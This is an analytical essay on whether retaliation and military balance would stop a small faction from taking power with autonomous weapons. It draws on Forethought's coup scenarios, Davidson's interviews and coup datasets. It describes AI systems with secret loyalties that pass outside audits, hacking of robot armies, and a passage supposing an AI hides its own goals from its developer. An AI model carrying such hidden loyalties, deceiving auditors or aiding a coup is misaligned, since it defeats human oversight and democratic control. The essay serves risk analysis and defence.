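# Retaliation and the balance of force as limits on takeover with autonomous weapons

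## The argument and the terms it depends on

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Most public argument about these weapons is about whether they will kill the wrong people in war, and who is responsible when they do. A smaller debate is about their use to seize power. Every ruler so far has needed other people to use force on their behalf, and those people can refuse. Some researchers fear that machines that obey any order would remove this check, allowing a handful of people to take over a country and then perhaps others. Sceptics reply that a would-be dictator with many drones would still have to deal with the rest of the army, the population and foreign states, all of which can hit back.

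*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very fast AI progress would bring, argues that even a dictator relies on a coalition of supporters to run the state and put down uprisings. This limits the dictator's power, because unhappy supporters can leave or overthrow their leader. A totally loyal army and police force of drones and robots would end that dependence. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions or billions of armed drones directed by a powerful AI, enough to beat any military in the world and, domestically, to follow every citizen around. His main fear is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", meaning too few people in control of the drones.

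### Which weapons count

Governments have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so the Pentagon's is a convenient place to start. It depends on what the human operator does, and much less on how sophisticated the machine is. It covers any weapon that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023), including weapons with a supervisor who can override them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls this a functional test rather than a physical one, so the same drone may or may not count as autonomous depending on its software. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, so the official wording may change.

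People often confuse autonomous weapons with remotely piloted drones and with AI that only recommends targets. A drone's remote pilot watches a video feed, picks the target and fires. When AI recommends targets, a person decides what to hit. Academics describe such a person as "in the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches this term roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category. A person "on the loop" supervises a weapon that can act by itself.

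The difficulty of a takeover depends on how many people have to go along with it. If every drone needs its own pilot, sending 10,000 drones against a capital takes 10,000 willing pilots, any of whom can refuse. Software that recommends targets lets each person get through more of them, but someone still has to approve each one. With autonomous weapons, one order might be enough. *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (Business Today, 2026) reported Amodei's warning about a single leader in command of 10 million drones. Supervised weapons fall in between, since a supervisor can still refuse, but only by stepping in to stop a machine that is already attacking, whereas a pilot can refuse by doing nothing.

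Autonomy in this sense covers only targeting. The machines may still need people to fuel, arm and repair them, and those people can also refuse. Fully autonomous fleets are also mostly still in the future. Amodei notes that most of the weapons used in Ukraine are not fully autonomous, and Choussat (2026) observed in July that drone warfare still depends on humans to tell friend from enemy.

### Seizure, consolidation, expansion

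In this report, a faction is a small group inside or outside a government that tries to take power for itself. Its takeover can have up to three stages, and different people could stop it at each stage.

Seizure is the stage in which the faction displaces the government. Other armed units are best placed to respond, but they may have only hours. In an AI-enabled coup, AI systems do what human supporters would otherwise have to do during the seizure. Tom Davidson, who works at Forethought, a research group that has published a detailed report on such coups, pointed out in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that a handful of battalions has often been enough for a coup. They take symbolic targets and create a shared belief that nobody is resisting. A faction would therefore need only enough machines to do the work of those battalions, not a fully automated army. It might not even have to fire,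 since a leader whose automated army plainly obeys could simply let opponents know who would win.

In the consolidation stage, the faction makes the country's institutions and people obey. The population can now respond, as can officials and any soldiers the faction still needs. Davidson expects that a military coup in the United States today would cause uproar and bring everything to a halt, and that human soldiers would be very reluctant to fire on the crowds. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, added that uncertainty about whether soldiers would refuse is enough to make plotters cautious. Davidson answers that machines which follow instructions would fire, and that a general strike loses its force if AI and robots can also do the country's work. Doing that work would require far more than autonomous weapons.

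Expansion is the stage in which the faction subdues other states, and foreign governments are the ones who can respond. Davidson guesses that anyone who wanted the whole world would do best to start with the United States. The interview includes a comparison from the researcher Carl Shulman. The British Empire went from 1% of world output in 1500 to 8% in 1900, and the United States already has about 25%. A 25% share can't grow eightfold, so the comparison has to use the ratio of a country's output to the rest of the world's. Britain's ratio rose from 1:99 to 8:92, a factor of about 8.6. Applying the same factor to the American ratio of 1:3 would give the United States roughly 74% of the world economy, a dominant position. But Britain's rise took four centuries, and much of the dispute is about whether rivals would allow a much faster one.

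### The objection, premise by premise

Sceptics have seldom written their case out in full. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, an essay from the Future of Life Institute, which has publicised the case against autonomous weapons, reported a strong impression that parts of the effective altruism movement doubted the issue's importance. Its author had not seen the argument made in any detail or in writing. Applied to takeover, the objection needs five premises:

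1. The faction's force is not overwhelming. Somebody else has enough strength to stop it or hurt it badly.
2. Others will see the attempt early enough to act.
3. They can respond, which takes working weapons, communications and organisation as well as strength on paper.
4. They will be willing to respond, despite what it costs them.
5. The faction expects all this and holds back, or it goes ahead and loses.

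The premise that others will see the attempt is weakest for seizure. Ordinary plotters have to recruit people, any of whom could reveal the plot. Davidson worries about secret loyalties, meaning AI systems that appear to respect the law while serving one person. Someone could plant such a loyalty inside an AI company years before an army deploys the systems, possibly without a single accomplice, so the first visible sign might be the coup itself.

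By the time of consolidation, everyone can see what has happened, but the premise that they can do anything about it is doubtful. Protests work when soldiers might refuse to shoot, and strikes work when rulers need the workers. People also become less willing to resist, since, as Wiblin remarked, those who think resistance is hopeless have more reason to stay out of trouble and go to work.

Willingness to retaliate is most in doubt when the attacker is trying to expand into other countries. Amodei is unsure whether a democracy would use nuclear weapons to stop a drone swarm, even one with a substantial chance of conquering it, because a swarm might rank somewhere between a conventional and a nuclear attack. An attacker could decide to gamble that the democracy would not. Amodei also suggests that countries might fall to AI surveillance and propaganda with no clear moment at which a nuclear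 reply would make sense. The problem would again be that nobody sees the attempt in time.

### Deterrence, and how it fails

Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by threatening unacceptable harm in return. Speeding fines work this way, by penalizing drivers afterwards rather than physically preventing them from speeding. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, as a good lock discourages a bicycle thief. The main punishment in this debate is nuclear retaliation, which depends on second-strike capability (the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still respond with a devastating one). Counter-drone defences and army units that stay loyal to the government are forms of denial.

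The distinction matters for the fifth premise. Punishment only works on a faction that believes the threat and minds the harm. If the faction goes ahead anyway, bombing the country it has captured does not restore the old government. Denial works even on reckless factions, because it defeats them, but it is harder to arrange. Amodei argues that only comparably powerful AI could match a leader's drones in quality or number, so whether countermeasures work depends on the balance of power in AI. That is plausible for a war between states with a wide gap between them, but less obviously true of a coup, where the defenders may start out with most of the army.

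A check on a takeover can fail because the people behind it are unable, unwilling or too late to act. Wiblin and Davidson raised all three problems when they discussed whether foreign countries would rescue the United States from a coup. Davidson called the idea that they would "one of the less convincing objections", since even in weak countries without nuclear weapons, outsiders impose sanctions but rarely manage to restore democracy. Wiblin replied that most people don't care much about a coup in Equatorial Guinea but would care a lot about a permanent one in Washington. Davidson agreed that the motive would be stronger but thought American military and economic power would make intervention much harder. Wiblin added that once the faction behind the coup controls the nuclear chain of command, fear of retaliation could keep everyone out. Nuclear weapons, which might protect other states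 from the faction, therefore also protect it from intervention.

### A weak claim and a strong one

Someone who says that drones won't be enough for a takeover could be making the weak claim that autonomous weapons alone do not suffice or the strong claim that a takeover with them is infeasible.

People who worry about takeover can accept the weak claim, and largely do. Amodei lists autonomous weapons alongside AI surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice, and Davidson agrees that a country with only its army automated would still stop functioning after a coup. But the weak claim is not very reassuring, because a takeover might need little besides the weapons, perhaps only a lawful claim to office and a few cooperative generals.

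The strong claim requires some check to hold reliably at a stage that matters. Sceptics have an advantage because the faction has to get through every stage, so its opponents only have to stop it once. If, for illustration, the faction had a one-in-two chance at each of three stages, it would take over the world one time in eight, but it would still seize a country half the time and keep it a quarter of the time. The later odds also depend on the earlier results, since a faction that has captured a rich state can use that state's resources in the next stage. Checks on expansion also don't protect the people already under its rule. Amodei describes a world of several AI powers in which none can overpower the others but each can still repress its own population.

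Davidson thinks a tiny group probably won't take over the United States, but is not confident enough to put the chance below 1%. The main reason for this cautious optimism is that many people share power today, can see the danger coming, and have an interest in insisting on AI systems that won't help with a coup. Retaliation is not the main reason, and it would be unnecessary if they succeeded in getting such systems.

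### How earlier sceptics handled the worry

Takeover was a side issue in the early arguments about banning autonomous weapons. In *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* (2017), Kyle Bogosian urged effective altruists not to campaign against them. The post mostly deals with moral responsibility, the frequency of war and arms races. It comes closest to takeover when it discusses the possibility that hackers or a hostile AI might capture the weapons. Bogosian answered that a machine able to reason about military rules would probably resist strange orders about as well as a soldier does.

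Readers brought up dictatorship in the comments. One described a leader who loses an election but still holds the launch codes for an "invincible robot army", which could remove the human agents sent to escort the leader out of the White House. Bogosian replied with a good part of the sceptics' case. He argued that competing groups can get new weapons too, so one should start by doubting that a technology will favour one kind of group over another. He added that revolutions are almost always asymmetric anyway, and that civilians don't own fighter jets now. He also argued that pacifying a rebellion takes intelligence, local cooperation and legitimacy, and that autonomous weapons are terrible for all of these.

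Bogosian conceded the central point, that an army of generally intelligent robots could let leaders stop a rebellion without worrying about the loyalty of police and soldiers. Bogosian proposed giving the machines ethical guidelines against killing their own people, which helps only if someone other than the faction writes the guidelines. Beyond that, Bogosian called the problem "a little too far out and speculative" to plan around. Another commenter, citing Erica Chenoweth's research on civil resistance, replied that protest movements succeed partly by getting members of the regime to defect, which looks much harder when the essential members are robots.

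Bogosian expected automation to be slow, noting that destroyer crews had shrunk only from 350 to 250 in seventy years.

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, made a different sceptical argument in the same year, against the film *Slaughterbots*. In the film, as CNAS (2017) summarises it, militaries build tiny autonomous drones that kill with an explosive charge to the head, and terrorists get hold of them. Mind Matters (2018) quotes Scharre's list of the film's doubtful assumptions, one of which is that no effective defences exist. This is an argument from denial, but it was about terrorists, whereas a faction inside a government might command the defences as well as the drones. In a follow-up that CNAS (2018) excerpts, Scharre observed that people who agree on what is technically feasible still disagree about what will happen, for reasons that have as much to do with politics and institutions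 as with engineering.

Two years after the first post, Bogosian published *On AI weapons* under the forum name kbog (2019). Bogosian still found no compelling reason to oppose the weapons, but complained that critics spent too much time on accidents and moral dilemmas and too little on who would control the weapons in a domestic power struggle.

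## Scenario studies: how a small group could take a government with autonomous weapons

Researchers have since studied the domestic power struggle that Bogosian thought critics neglected, especially in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The report is a scenario study, which describes step by step how something that has never happened could happen.

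A scenario study can show that a path to takeover is coherent. If each step follows from the last and none requires anything impossible, anyone who calls the outcome impossible has to say which step fails. But the study can't show how probable the outcome is, because each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as described, and the same outcome might come about in ways nobody has written down. Scenarios are more useful for finding the points at which someone could stop a faction, and for checking whether they would still have the means to do it.

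Davidson and colleagues assume AI far more capable than anything available when they published in April 2025. It would outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and it could control robots that replace soldiers and factory workers. They note that many researchers and industry leaders consider this plausible within five or ten years, and they think it probable enough to plan for. Someone who expects much weaker AI can reject the scenarios for that reason alone.

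### Doing without supporters

Forethought names three risk factors that could let a small group manage without the many willing people a coup normally needs.

An AI system has a singular loyalty when it puts the orders of one person or a small group above everything else, including the law. Such a loyalty can be open, and it can arise without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's examples, military officials buy robot soldiers during tensions with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey their commander-in-chief, and everyone is in a hurry. Engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. This would be hard to decide even with plenty of time, because the authorities disagree about what is legal in a constitutional crisis, and a robot may have less information about recent events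 than a human soldier, which makes it easier to deceive.

Secret loyalties could spread because AI systems would increasingly design other AI systems. If the systems doing research at a leading company are loyal to its chief executive, they can build the same loyalty into their successors, and eventually into the software for weapons. In 2025 engineers could train a model to hide a purpose, but Forethought describes the results as basic and easy to discover.

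Exclusive access means that a few people have much stronger AI than everyone else. This could happen because costs are rising, governments may merge projects for security reasons, and whoever first automates AI research could get far ahead of competitors. Davidson puts a 40% chance on software improvements alone producing three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI research is automated. A company four months behind would then face a gap like the one between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Inside the leading company, executives could replace most of the staff with AI and keep the best systems for themselves. The report acknowledges some evidence against this trend. By one count, only four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. Davidson and colleagues still think the forces towards concentration are stronger.

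Exclusive access is the most important of these for the argument about retaliation. Forethought grants that if everyone had the same powerful AI, a small group would still struggle to take over a country, because others could keep it in check. The disagreement with sceptics is therefore largely about whether enough people will have the tools to do so.

### Four ways to get an army

The report describes four ways to get an armed force that needs no soldiers. All except a secret build-up work only if the state has already deployed fully autonomous weapons widely, though not necessarily throughout its army.

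The simplest route is through a flawed command structure. A head of state or senior officer orders the machines to carry out a coup, and they obey because their designers gave that person's orders too much weight. This works only if the machines have no rule against following illegal orders, or have one that the leader can get around. Forethought suggests that a leader could use a very capable AI adviser to search for a legal loophole. Machines trained to follow the letter of the law might accept a loophole that human officers may not take seriously.

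Davidson discussed this route in August 2025 on episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. A president could take it openly, leaving no hidden plot for anyone to expose. Existing weapons do what their operators tell them, so the president only has to insist that the new ones do the same. The host, Daniel Filan, remarked that because all of this is arguably legal, anyone who resisted might at some point be the one carrying out a coup. I think this is one of the hardest cases for the sceptic.

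 A colonel with a loyal brigade may be perfectly able to hit back and still not know on which day to do it.

With secret loyalties, the person who gains control can be outside the chain of command. Someone must plant the loyalty, it must survive every later generation of AI and every test, and the army must then buy weapons that the compromised AI designed or runs. One dominant AI company makes this easier, because nobody else would be skilled enough to check its work. Davidson told AXRP that the technical hurdles are still high, and he doesn't know whether anyone could overcome them. A general-purpose model would probably not fly the drones itself. An army would use hundreds of specialised systems that interact in complicated ways, and the loyalty would have to reach them while contractors review the designs and security staff look for Chinese sabotage. Someone might also invent a better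 test five years later and expose the scheme by running it on a stored copy of the model.

A faction could also hack the machines, disabling some and taking over the rest. This would require a large lead in hacking ability, and would be easier if many weapons shared the same flaws, for example because one company's AI designed most of them in a rush. In the report's example, a president and a few officials have sole access to the best hacking tools. When the legislature opposes the president, the group disables part of the robotic army and uses the rest to impose martial law. A regime that relies on hacked weapons seems unstable, though, because the weapons' owners will be trying to regain control of them.

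A rapid, secret build-up requires factories that run without human workers and exclusive access to AI that can design weapons, but the army need not have deployed autonomous weapons first. Today a private army takes many people a long time to build, and some of them would reveal the plan. Forethought imagines a head of state who abuses procurement rules to build a personal guard, or a company that openly becomes an industrial giant and switches its factories to making drones when the government tries to break it up. Davidson and colleagues consider it riskier and less plausible for a chief executive to build an army in secret from the start. A rapid, secret build-up also leaves the group facing the most opponents, because the regular army is intact and still under lawful command.

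A faction doesn't have to command the whole army if it can stop the rest from acting. According to a footnote in the Forethought report, a head of state who couldn't make the machines attack might still be able to stop them from defending anyone. Davidson gave AXRP an example in which 10% of the machines are secretly loyal to the faction, which would be enough because the other 90% do nothing during a constitutional crisis. In this case, a rule that military robots stay out of politics removes nine tenths of the force that could have resisted.

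Another of the report's scenarios reaches a similar result without autonomous weapons. Most of the military relies on the same AI adviser, and a group of officers hacks it. The adviser then tells everyone that the coup has broad support and is already over, and nobody in the military seriously opposes it.

### Project Prometheus

The report's main illustration combines all three risk factors. In 2030 the US government launches Project Prometheus, which puts frontier AI development and computing power under a single authority to build superintelligence and use it for national security. The government appoints Dr Nathan Reeves to run the project and gives him very broad powers. At this point Congress, the president and the AI companies are all still strong enough to insist on a different arrangement and get it. But Reeves has done nothing wrong yet, and the security argument for a single project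 is respectable.

Once the project has an AI system that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Nobody in the story objects, even though the researchers are well placed to raise the alarm and the disappearance of dozens of teams would be hard to miss. The report's general explanation is that executives have wide latitude in running their organisations and strong reasons to automate research, so the change would look like ordinary management.

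Reeves then begins to worry that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into weapons. An AI adviser that only he can use proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and he orders it done. Outsiders can now act only if they find the hidden loyalty. They run rigorous security tests, but the project is so far ahead that no outside organisation can detect it. The Pentagon could still refuse to buy systems it can't check, but it buys them anyway, and soon the military is deploying drones, tanks and communication networks that are all secretly loyal to Reeves. Foreign governments can presumably see the deployment, but to them it would look like an American arms build-up.

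When the president moves to escalate a dispute with another country, Reeves sends armed robots to surround the White House. The generals find that they can't override the robots, and Reeves proclaims himself the country's new leader.

The story mentions generals who watch helplessly but no human soldiers, so a sceptic would ask where the rest of the army is. For the ending to be plausible, the machines must have replaced nearly every unit that could reach Washington in time, or the remaining units must be unable to organise. The compromised communication networks may therefore matter more than the tanks, because a brigade that can't reach its headquarters or neighbouring units doesn't know whether anyone else is fighting.

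The public doesn't appear in the story either. Elsewhere Forethought argues that AI workers could make strikes ineffective, but Prometheus has automated an army and a laboratory, not a national economy, so strikes might still work. The foreign state on the brink of war with the United States has some reason to welcome the takeover, since Reeves has just removed the president who was escalating. America's allies would welcome it less, but Davidson doubts that foreign intervention would work.

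Much of the plot also depends on there being only one project. A second laboratory of similar ability could test the first laboratory's systems and might discover their loyalty to Reeves. If it also supplied half of the army's machines, Reeves would command only the other half. Davidson and colleagues agree that the danger is significantly higher with a single project, but they see a serious risk even with several.

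### Where the 10,000 drones come from

80,000 Hours asked Davidson how few robots could stage a coup. Davidson answered that it could be surprisingly few, perhaps as few as 10,000 drones. They would only need to do what a few battalions have sometimes done in successful coups, which includes intimidating key people. Such a force couldn't defeat the army, and Davidson doesn't suggest that it could.

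Davidson takes the underlying theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* (2014). Soldiers don't want to fight their own side, and they want to end up with the winner, so what they do depends mostly on what they expect other soldiers to do. Suppose ten brigades could reach the capital, and any four of them together could defeat the faction. All ten commanders oppose the coup, but none wants to fight alongside only one or two others. If each expects the rest to move, they all move and the faction loses, but if each expects the rest to stay in barracks, they all stay and the faction wins, with no change in the brigades or the commanders' opinions. The faction therefore has to convince each commander that the others will stay, for example by seizing a radio station and announcing a victory that nobody contradicts.

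Davidson didn't calculate the figure of 10,000 drones, and it depends on several assumptions. Producing that many would be much easier than making them autonomous and keeping them under the faction's control without anyone noticing. Ukraine made an estimated 4.5 million drones in 2025, or more than 10,000 a day, according to Council on Foreign Relations figures in Daily Maverick's *Autonomous weapons, agentic AI and the future of prompt warfare* (2026).

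A more doubtful assumption is that drones would persuade other officers that much of the army supports the coup. When a general's troops occupy the capital, officers see fellow soldiers taking part and may draw that conclusion. A swarm from a private factory gives them no such evidence, and if anything suggests that the faction couldn't find any soldiers. Davidson offered the estimate while discussing forces that a company builds for itself, where this problem is worst. The estimate would be more plausible for a president or general whose machines already belong to the army. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin made the related suggestion that a company might ally itself with a president who chooses not to enforce the law against it.

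Davidson also added the condition that the faction's AI is very good at political strategy, including building alliances and making the faction look stronger than it is. But in the AXRP interview, Davidson expected AI to develop strategic planning later than skills like coding and mathematics. Engineers can check a program automatically, but a political plan is much harder to learn from because it plays out over time in a complicated society.

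Finally, drones have to do the work of soldiers. They can easily threaten a minister, but arresting one, searching a building or running a checkpoint for three weeks might require humanoid robots or people.

So the estimate is mostly a guess about how commanders would react. 10,000 drones may be more than enough if commanders think the takeover has already succeeded, but far too few if one armoured division decides to fight. As a fairly inexpensive defence, commanders could agree in advance to treat any seizure of the capital by machines as hostile, whatever is announced on the radio, and practise reaching each other when the normal networks are down.

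### Objections and replies

On AXRP, Filan raised the objection that if powerful AI lets someone do a bad thing, other people can use powerful AI to stop it. Davidson replied that the two sides may not have equal tools. With exclusive access, the faction has better AI. With singular loyalties, its opponents might have equally good AI but be unable to use it to control the government's robots or tanks, because the government decides what software they run.

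Filan also doubted that a company's leader would risk a coup. He argued that an AI system able to hide its loyalty to the chief executive from every outside tester might also be hiding a goal of its own from the chief executive. Even a leader who was 95% sure of the system's loyalty would face a 5% chance of handing the country to the AI, and heads of AI companies already have comfortable lives. Davidson was not convinced, because the company could keep better tests than the outsiders have, and teaching a system to pass the outsiders' tests doesn't teach it to pass the company's own. But he conceded that a company worried about this would hesitate to push its AI into the military quickly, which a coup would probably require. That worry would restrain a faction even if nobody else could retaliate.

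Other critics reject this kind of scenario more broadly. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay from Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the *AI 2027* scenario "a speculative smorgasbord of national security concerns". It also dismisses Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that advanced AI could overthrow the US government. The Forethought scenarios are speculative too, which is a good reason not to read them as forecasts. But this criticism is less useful for deciding which precautions to take, because it doesn't identify a step in them that would fail.

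A gradual takeover may be harder for the sceptic to answer than one in which robots surround the White House. *Pathways to collapse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes governments that build AI surveillance for plausible security reasons, after which a new regime or the security services turn it on journalists and political opponents. Civilian oversight erodes gradually. Other armed units and foreign states would be as strong as before, but they would have no obvious moment to use that strength.

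Davidson's probabilities are openly guesses and aren't derived from the scenarios. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that any number would be made up, and later gave AXRP a "very made up" 10% for an AI-enabled coup in the United States. Davidson reasoned that some steps are likely, such as a handful of companies building superintelligent AI and their leaders wanting more influence. Others are less likely, such as a leader deciding to do something really egregious, and the plan then working. Two steps at 40% each give 16%, which Davidson treated as in the region of 10%. Davidson then wondered whether the total should be higher, because either a company or a president could do it. If each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one coup would be 19%. Another interview with Davidson, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, also has a figure of 10%, over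 the next 30 years.

### Acting while power is still spread out

Davidson is cautiously optimistic because many people share power today. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson said that employees of an AI company don't want a few colleagues to gain complete control of it, and that the rest of society, which has most of the money and weapons, doesn't want one company to gain control of everyone. If both groups see the danger in time, they can use their current bargaining power to decide how automation happens and keep some of that power afterwards.

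The balance of force matters earlier than critics of this argument usually suppose, because Congress doesn't need to defeat a robot army if it can refuse to pay for one that obeys a single person. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and let no one direct enough of it to stage a coup. This resembles the old practice of counterbalancing, in which rulers divide their armed forces into separate bodies able to block one another. On AXRP, Davidson suggested a version for individual machines, in which one company's AI controls a robot and another company's can shut it down. But whoever controls the off switch can also use it on the machines defending the government.

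The recommendations for AI companies include rules against helping with coups, outside audits for secret loyalties, and sharing powerful systems with several independent groups. The American military provides some evidence that suitable rules are possible, since it fights effectively but would be very unlikely to help a president seize power. Davidson thinks well-designed machines could be even more reliable than human soldiers.

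The main weakness of precautions that begin with military procurement is that they may come too late to catch a secret loyalty. The warning signs will probably also be ambiguous. Davidson expects people who worry about secret loyalties to be told that they have no evidence, while the foreign threat is real. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards before attempting a coup. However, some would be difficult for the leader to remove alone, and a leader who never sees a clear opportunity may never attempt a coup.

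People who see the danger might also respond by trying to take control first. A government that fears a coup by an AI company could put its own loyalists in charge of the company, and its opponents would have reason to do the same when they won office. Davidson's argument holds only if the groups fear losing control more than they hope to gain it, and agree on limits while none is confident of winning.

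## Records of coups: how other armed units stop or allow a seizure of power

Soldiers and officials have attempted hundreds of coups since 1950, and about half succeeded. None of these attempts relied on autonomous weapons, but they are good evidence of how armed units behave with only hours to respond to an attempt to seize the government.

### What counts as a coup

Political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne maintain a widely used list of coups. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and visible attempt by people inside the state to remove the chief executive. These people are usually soldiers but can be civilian officials. Attempts by rebels, protesters or invading armies don't count. A general who bluntly advises a prime minister to resign doesn't count either, because that is legal. An attempt counts even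 if nobody dies, and most are bloodless. It succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a threshold that Powell and Thyne admit is somewhat arbitrary.

Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier lists of coups, checked the events against news archives and removed hundreds that did not meet their criteria. This left 457 attempts in 94 countries between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. More than two thirds were in Africa and the Americas. Attempts became rarer after the 1960s, but 12 of the 18 from 2003 onwards succeeded. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* gives 245 successes in the same dataset up to 2024, about half of all attempts. In a note of 29 August 2026, Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger that day and said that substantial revisions to the data would follow.

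The success rate of one half covers only visible attempts. Powell and Thyne leave out plots that never got that far, partly because governments invent plots to justify repression. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a separate and broader list, includes them, with 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. The success rate is 54% without the conspiracies and 41% if they all count as failures, and there must be many other conspiracies that nobody heard about. Plotters tend to wait until their chances look good, so a randomly chosen colonel would have a much lower chance of success than the average in either list.

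Many coup plots presumably end during recruitment, and a faction with obedient machines could skip most of that stage. More plots would then lead to an attempt, even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed than past ones.

The data also provide little evidence about a president who uses the army to escape legal limits. Powell and Thyne removed 52 such "self-coups" from their candidate list because the chief executive can't unseat himself. The 50% figure isn't a reliable guide for a country like the United States either. Europe had only 12 attempts in 61 years, four of them successful, and coups have been rare in mature democracies everywhere.

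### Why soldiers follow the likely winner

In *Seizing power*, Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Davidson's claim that 10,000 drones might be enough for a coup draws on this book. Singh found that success was strongly correlated with the plotters' ability to make their victory look inevitable. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* attributes this to the position of units on the ground, which can't easily tell whether a coup will succeed and face extreme danger if they choose the wrong side.

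A game with two army units, North and South, shows how armed units can stop or allow a coup. Each unit's commander must choose whether to defend the government or join the coup before knowing what the other will do. Both would rather keep the government, but above all they want to avoid fighting each other. The numbers below are invented and measure how much each commander likes each outcome, with North's number first.

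| | South defends | South joins |
|---|---|---|
| **North defends** | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **North joins** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

The game has two stable outcomes. If both units defend the government, neither commander has a reason to switch, because switching alone would reduce a unit's payoff from 4 to 0. If both join the coup, neither has a reason to switch either, even though both would prefer the old government. The commanders' opinion of the government therefore doesn't determine which outcome they reach.

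Let *p* be the North commander's estimate of the probability that South will defend. On average, defending is worth 4*p* to North, and joining is worth 3(1 − *p*). Defending is better only if 4*p* > 3(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above 3/7, or about 43%.

On an ordinary day North might put *p* at 90%. Defending is then worth 3.6 and joining 0.3, so a lone plotter has no chance. If the plotters capture the radio station and announce that South is with them, *p* might fall to 30%. Defending is then worth 1.2 and joining 2.1, so North joins. South has heard a similar claim about North and also joins, so the false announcement comes true because both commanders believed it.

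Extra firepower has much less effect than the broadcast, which moved the commander's beliefs by 60 percentage points. Suppose North gets new tanks and would now win a fight with South, though with losses, so that a split is worth 1 to North instead of 0. Defending is then worth 1 + 3*p* and joining 3 − 2*p*, which lowers the threshold for defending from 43% to 40%. With *p* at 30%, North still joins.

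Firepower does decide the game if one unit is so strong that it can defeat the other without losing anything. If North were that strong, it would get 4 from saving the government alone and 3 from imposing the coup alone, so it would defend the government whatever South did. People who imagine a swarm that could beat the whole army have this situation in mind. A faction with that much force wouldn't need to persuade anyone, but most coup plotters have had far less.

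A broadcast also lets each unit know what the others have heard, which private messages can't do. If the plotters phone North and claim to have won, North doesn't know what South has heard. After a radio announcement, North knows that South heard it and that South knows North heard it. Holding a building such as the presidential palace helps the plotters for a similar reason. Everyone knows that it is normally well guarded, so whoever is inside must have got past the guards or won them over.

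Generals may be able to get other officers to go along with a coup without seizing a radio station. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Filan's AXRP interview, Davidson described a tactic from Singh's book in which the plotters call the senior officers to a meeting and announce that everyone there has agreed to a coup. Some have agreed and others have been ambiguous, but nobody wants to be the first to object, so each officer sees the others stay silent. Davidson added that the claims have to be believable, so plotters say that senior generals back them rather than that everyone in the country loves them.

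The correlation Singh found doesn't prove that looking like winners causes plotters to succeed, since plotters with wide support will also find it easier to look like winners. The interviews help address this problem because they include people who had to choose a side. Sutton, who reviewed the book favourably, noted that the case studies rely mainly on research in Ghana, where Singh and his associates interviewed both participants and bystanders.

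### Moscow, August 1991

Singh's book has a chapter on the Soviet coup of 1991, whose failure is hard to explain by firepower. The plotters included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, so they formally controlled the army, the police and the security service. On 19 August they announced that Mikhail Gorbachev, whom they had confined to his holiday home in Crimea, was too ill to govern, and they sent tanks into Moscow. Powell and Thyne point out that the plotters deposed Gorbachev for only three days, which can hardly be called a success.

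The leaders of the August 1991 coup in the Soviet Union failed to convince others that they would win. They did not manage to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament and denounced the coup as illegal. State television, which the plotters were supposed to control, showed the scene on the evening news. Viewers could also see the hands of Gennady Yanayev, the acting president, shaking at the plotters' press conference.

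An officer watching television that evening learned that a prominent politician was resisting and still free, and that every other officer with a television knew it too. This raised *p* in the two-unit game. Some troops in Moscow changed sides, the KGB's special forces did not storm the parliament, and on 21 August the defence minister pulled the army out.

Obedient machines would have solved part of the plotters' problem, because they would not have refused to storm the building or gone over to Yeltsin. But the plotters themselves were hesitant, and such machines still need someone to give them orders. The coup might also have failed later, since the plotters would still have faced the crowds in Moscow and the governments of the Soviet republics.

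### Coups by a handful of soldiers

If expectations matter so much, a very small force should sometimes be enough to seize power. Forethought gives three examples from a 2020 book by Erica De Bruin, a political scientist who studies coup prevention. About 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, 60 deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and only ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

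The dates for Dahomey and Ghana are correct, and both coups took place in December. Forethought dates the coup in Gabon to 1963, but it happened in February 1964. French troops put M'Ba back in office within about two days, so the coup failed by Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule. It still shows how few soldiers it can take to capture a president, but it is a poor example of a small force keeping power.

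These cases are famous because they are extreme, and there is no similar list of tiny groups that guards arrested at the gate, so the cases are not evidence that ten soldiers usually win. All three countries also had small armies, so 150 soldiers were a larger share of the total than they would be in France or the United States.

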